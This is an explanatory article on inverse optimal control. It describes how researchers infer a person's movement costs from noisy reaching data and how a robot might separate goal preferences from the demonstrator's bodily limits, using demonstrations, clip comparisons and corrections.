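An observer with a model of a person's arm can predict how that arm would move for each possible goal, then compare the predictions with what the person did. Schultheis and colleagues do this for reaching movements, with a method that allows for imperfect senses, motor noise and effort.

### How the inference works

The method describes the arm at time t with a list of numbers, xₜ, such as the position and speed of the hand. These change according to

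$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + V \xi_t + \varepsilon_t\, C u_t$$

A describes how the arm moves without a new command, and B describes the effect of the motor command uₜ. The third term is noise of a constant typical size, and the fourth is signal-dependent noise.

People don't know exactly where their hand is. In the model, a person combines noisy sensations with a prediction from their last command to estimate the state, x̃ₜ. They then send the command uₜ = −Lₜx̃ₜ, where Lₜ sets how strongly they respond to each part of the estimate. The best Lₜ depends on both the person's costs and their noise.

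The observer sees the movement but not the person's estimate or command, so the observer must maintain a belief about what the person believes. Suppose a woman's hand is on course but she thinks it has drifted left, so she steers right. An observer who ignored her mistake might infer that she wants to avoid something on the left.

To score one candidate set of costs, the observer goes through these steps:

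1. Calculate how someone with this body and these costs would interpret their senses and choose their commands.
2. Estimate what the person believes about their hand at the start.
3. Predict the next state, with a probability for each possibility.
4. Note the probability of what actually happened, and use it to update the estimate of the person's belief.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the movement ends, then multiply the probabilities together.

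The observer then searches for the costs with the highest score. The prediction in step 3 is a bell curve, which is only approximately right when the noise depends on an uncertain command. Schultheis and colleagues compared the bell curve with 10,000 simulated reaches and found almost no difference.

### Why the noise model matters

A simpler task shows how a wrong noise model leads to wrong costs. Suppose a man slides a mug along a counter towards a mark 1 m away. He chooses a push u, measured by how far it sends the mug on average, and the mug's stopping point has a standard deviation of 20% of u. If effort costs him ru², his average cost is

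$$(1-u)^2 + 0.04\,u^2 + r\,u^2$$

The best push is 1/(1.04 + r). With r = 0.01, the mug stops at 95 cm on average. He holds back mainly because harder pushes are less accurate. An observer who ignored the noise, or assumed it was the same for every push, would attribute the whole shortfall to effort and estimate r at 0.05, five times its true value.

Schultheis and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated reaches with one joint. The simulated person minimised

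$$(p_T - p^*)^2 + (v\,\dot p_T)^2 + (f F_T)^2 + \frac{r}{M-1}\sum_t u_t^2$$

Here p_T, ṗ_T and F_T are the hand's position, speed and force at the end, p* is the target, and M is the number of time steps. The observer had to recover v, f and r, which set the penalties on arriving fast, arriving with force and using effort. The table gives the average error in the logarithms of these three numbers, based on 100 reaches for each setting.

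| Observer's noise model | Error | Equivalent factor, if the logarithms are natural |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signal-dependent noise | 0.027 | 1.03 |
| Signal-dependent noise left out | 1.766 | 5.8 |
| Average amount of noise at every moment | 0.702 | 2.0 |

Even the observer in the last row had an unrealistic advantage, because finding the average amount of noise required knowing the true costs.

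Inference with the correct noise model was less accurate when the observer could see only the hand's position, as with many motion trackers. The error for effort was still only 0.04, but it rose to 0.11 for arrival speed and 0.26 for arrival force. The inferred costs still produced nearly the right positions, so the errors probably came from ambiguity in the data. A robot would need the speed and force penalties to infer whether someone wants a cup set down softly.

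The equations also let an observer estimate the dynamics and noise, but in these tests the observer knew both exactly. The error of 0.027 was therefore achieved with a perfect body model.

They also applied the method to recordings of a rhesus monkey that reached for a target and held its hand there for a reward. Reaches simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the monkey's. But nobody knows the monkey's true costs, and the recordings contained only positions, which different costs can reproduce about equally well.

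### Estimating the noise along with the costs

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to arms with more than one joint. With two joints, how bending the elbow moves the hand depends on the angle of the shoulder, so the equations are no longer linear. The method approximates these with linear equations near the recorded movement.

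The method also estimates part of the body model. In the reaching task, the observer had to infer the costs of effort and arrival speed and the amounts of motor and sensory noise. The researchers compared the method with one that, like the Boltzmann model, attributes variability to random choices of action. The table shows the median error, as a percentage of the true value, in four simulated tasks.

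| Task | Method with a noise model | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Moving to a target across open ground | 31% | 199% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Controlling a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

Another simulation shows how behaviour caused by poor sensing can be mistaken for a preference. An agent had to reach a target but could judge its own position well only near a light. It went towards the light first to find out where it was, then turned back to the target. The comparison method inferred a preference for the light's side of the room, while the new method correctly attributed the detour to the agent's uncertainty about its position.

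A man with poor eyesight might carry each letter to the window to read it before sorting it. A robot that inferred that he likes the window would carry the letters there too, even if it could read them in the dark with its camera.

All of these agents were simulated, and the observer knew the form of their dynamics and noise. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) tests an algorithm on the harder problem of estimating more unknowns, with eight cost weights and sixteen noise parameters to recover from simulated hand movements. The fitted model reproduced the average movement almost perfectly and its variability nearly as well.

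Some of the estimates were nevertheless badly wrong. The weight on final speed in one direction was almost five times too large, and one measure of noise in sensing position was nearly 700 times too large, although the estimate of how motor noise grows with the command was within 3% of its true value. An observer who checked only the predicted movements would have missed these errors, which didn't come from having too few recordings, because Karg and colleagues had given the algorithm the exact averages and variances.

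### Mistaken beliefs and real wishes

A person's expectations can also distort a movement. The man with the mug might stop short because he thinks the mark is nearer than it is, because hard pushes are tiring, or because he would rather fall short than overshoot. A robot should aim for the mark in the first two cases, but in the third it should leave a margin suited to its own accuracy.

In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate perceptual uncertainty, motor variability, prior beliefs and costs together. Calculating the best action for every combination of these would normally take too long, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. They used the cost function as the training signal, so the network needed no recordings of people. Training took ten minutes, and analyzing a typical set of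 60 trials then took about ten seconds.

Their simulations show which explanations are hard to separate:

- An expectation that targets are near looks like a dislike of overshooting.
- The same expectation can also look like a high cost of effort.
- The strength of someone's expectations trades off against how uncertain their senses are. Even an exact calculation couldn't separate these two from the basic task, so the researchers fixed the second at its true value.

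Knowing either the expectation or the penalty on effort made the other easier to estimate. Changing how well the person can see also helps to separate the two. Suppose the man expects marks to be about 80 cm away, and gives this expectation 10% weight in good light and 40% in dim light. He will judge the 1 m mark to be at 98 cm in good light and 92 cm in dim light. If he stopped short only to save effort, he would fall short by the same amount in either light.

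In a simulation of this remedy, 45 trials at each of two levels of uncertainty separated expectation from effort better than 90 trials at either level alone. A dislike of overshooting may be harder to separate this way, because someone who sees less clearly has good reason to leave a larger margin.

The researchers also applied the method to people throwing beanbags, sliding a virtual puck and producing a set amount of force. One person's beanbags overshot near targets and undershot distant ones, which the method attributed to an expectation close to the average distance. The researchers couldn't distinguish between the cost functions using one person's puck data. In the force task, one person's inferred expectation depended heavily on which cost function the researchers assumed. These people's true cost functions are unknown, so the results show which explanations fit the data but not which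 are correct.

### When the movement fits but the costs are wrong

Inverse optimal control can give unreliable weights to terms such as energy and jerk even when the list of terms is correct. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) simulated a two-joint reach with five possible terms, added errors of 0.1 to 10 degrees to the joint angles, and tried to recover the weights from a single movement.

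The recovered weights were close to the true ones at most noise levels. At some levels they were far off, although the movement still matched. The researchers attribute these errors to terms that favour similar movements, such as low joint speed and low jerk, because shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the best movement. They expect that using more than one recording would help.

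Dividing the weight wrongly between two reward terms matters little if a robot will discard both, but it matters more if one describes the goal and the other describes the body. For example, a man carrying soup may avoid sudden movements both to keep it from spilling and to protect a sore wrist, and an observer could attribute his caution entirely to the wrist.

The choice of algorithm matters too. Bečanović and colleagues warn against a popular shortcut that picks the weights that bring the recorded movement closest to meeting the mathematical conditions for an optimum. Earlier studies had found that errors of only 0.1 degrees could make this shortcut produce very different weights. Their own method avoids this problem and took about half a second per movement, versus eight for the standard approach.

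Their method leaves out limits on force and joint angle, partly because people rarely reach those limits in normal movements. But someone who needs all their strength to lift a kettle does reach the force limit, so the observer should include it. Menner and colleagues found that leaving out a limit made the inferred costs wrong.

The list of terms can also be wrong. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to test it. Each mixture of the candidate terms has a best movement, and the test measures the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest of these best movements. If the distance is large, no choice of weights can explain the recording and the list needs to change. The exact distance is usually too hard to compute, so they calculated upper and lower bounds for it in simple cases.

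A small distance doesn't show that the terms are correct. Suppose a woman moves her arm gently to avoid waking the cat on her lap. A list with a term for low joint acceleration might fit her movement very well even if it has no term for the cat.

### Splitting the cost before a robot uses it

A robot that will do the task with its own arm should keep the costs that describe the goal and drop those that describe the demonstrator's body. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review, notes that cost functions usually depend on the state of the movement, the motor command and the goal. This suggests keeping the terms for the state and the goal and dropping the term for the command.

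The robot then has to calculate a new plan using its own dynamics and noise. Suppose its pushes vary by 2%, compared with the man's 20%. If it drops his effort cost, its mug will stop less than 1 mm short of the mark on average. If it keeps his true effort cost of 0.01, the mug will stop about 1 cm short. If it keeps the mistaken estimate of 0.05, the mug will stop almost 5 cm short, as the man's did, even though the robot's pushes vary much less than his.

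If effort is dropped altogether, the robot may plan to use enormous forces in longer movements, because its commands aren't penalized. Karg and colleagues' model requires some penalty on every command. The robot should therefore replace the person's effort penalty with one for its own energy use and wear, and include the effort of anything the person still has to do.

The simple rule can also put a term on the wrong side, since the same term may reflect a wish or a limit.

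| Term in the recovered cost | Reason to keep it | Reason to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed on arrival | The object is fragile | The person has to slow down to be accurate |
| Low joint acceleration | The cup is full | Sudden movements strain the person's muscles |
| Staying near a window | The person enjoys the light | The person can't see well without it |
| Avoiding overshoot | An overshoot would break something | The person misjudges distances |

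The recording alone may not show whether a movement reflects the demonstrator's preferences or the body's limits, so someone has to judge. Comparing tasks can narrow the choice. Suppose the inferred weight on arrival speed is 4 when a woman puts down a glass and 1 when she puts down a wooden block of the same size and mass. A robot might keep the extra 3 as concern for the glass and attribute the remaining 1 to her body. But if she also dislikes the noise of the block hitting the table, at least part of that 1 is a preference too.

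In some models, very little remains once the costs of the body are removed. In their 2026 analysis of people touching a bar, Mehrdad and colleagues treated reaching the bar as a fixed requirement, and all seven of their cost terms described the movement of the arm. A robot that dropped those terms would be left with only the requirement to reach the bar. In their 2025 paper, Mehrdad and colleagues acknowledge that current models often fail to capture the balance between task costs and bodily costs.

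Another gap is that the reaching model of Schultheis and colleagues takes the movement's duration as given, so you can't tell from the recovered costs whether the person wanted to be quick. A designer would have to find the right pace for a robot another way. Schultheis and colleagues suggest using inferred costs to train humanoid robots, but they didn't test this.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the person's movements

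A robot can avoid many of these problems by asking people to judge its movements instead of demonstrating their own. Suppose the user who can't hold a coffee cup level compares two clips of the robot, one where it delivers a full cup and one where it spills three quarters of the coffee. The user's options are known exactly, and the user can choose a movement they could never have made.

With beta = 5, someone who wants the cup upright chooses the full cup 98% of the time. If "upright" and "spill" start out equally likely, one such answer gives odds of about 43 to 1 for "upright". The answer also counts against the goal of spilling exactly three quarters, which the demonstrations couldn't distinguish from the goal of keeping the cup upright.

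The body still affects how people answer. If a tremor makes the user press the wrong button 30% of the time, they will appear to choose the full cup on only 69% of trials. An observer who didn't know about the tremor would still infer the right preference from enough answers if the clips swapped sides at random, but would estimate the difference in value between the two clips at 0.16 instead of 0.75. Swapping sides also removes most of the bias caused by one button taking more effort to press.

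Comparisons give less information than demonstrations, since each answer can at best halve the number of possibilities. The robot must also be able to produce a good movement to show. Poor eyesight remains a problem, because a person can't object to a slight tilt they don't see in the clip.

Spoken instructions don't depend on how well a person can move their arm, but they can leave out details. For example, "Keep the cup level" doesn't specify how much the robot should slow down to avoid spilling the last few drops. People may also ask only for what they think is possible, and some conditions that affect movement also affect speech.

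Corrections fall between demonstrations and instructions. A user who can't carry a cup level across a room may be able to push the robot's wrist a few degrees when the cup starts to tilt. The user only has to supply the change, but the push still takes strength and may go in the wrong direction.

| Type of evidence | Movements the person can't make | Motor noise | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Never appear | Alters the movement | Alters the movement |
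| Comparison of clips | Can appear, if the robot can make them | Can cause a wrong button press | Can favour the easier button |
| Spoken instruction | The person can describe them | Little effect, unless it affects speech | Little effect |
| Pushing the robot | The person may be able to guide the robot to them | Adds unintended changes | Leaves small faults uncorrected |

Comparisons can also help to split a recovered cost. A designer who isn't sure whether someone cares about smooth movement could show them two clips in which the robot delivers an equally full cup of coffee in the same time, but moves smoothly in only one. If the person has no preference, the smoothness in their demonstrations probably came from their body. If they prefer the smooth clip, the robot should move smoothly near them, even if they prefer it only because sudden movements make them nervous.

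An observer can combine different types of evidence with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid \xi, a_1, \ldots, a_n) \propto P(r)\, P(\xi \mid r, \text{body}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid r)$$

Here ξ is the demonstration and a₁ to aₙ are the person's answers. This assumes that, once the reward is known, each piece of evidence is independent of the others.

The observer needs a model of the body even when it can ask the user questions. Suppose it still wrongly believes that the user could have spilled any amount of coffee. One demonstration reduces the probability of "upright" to 8%, and one choice of the full cup brings it back to 78%. After ten demonstrations, it takes seven such answers to make "upright" the more likely goal again, and a household robot might see hundreds of demonstrations for every question it asks.

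The observer would do better to treat the conflict between choices and demonstrations as evidence about the demonstrator's body. If someone chooses the full cup in every comparison but spills coffee in every demonstration, they probably can't hold the cup level.
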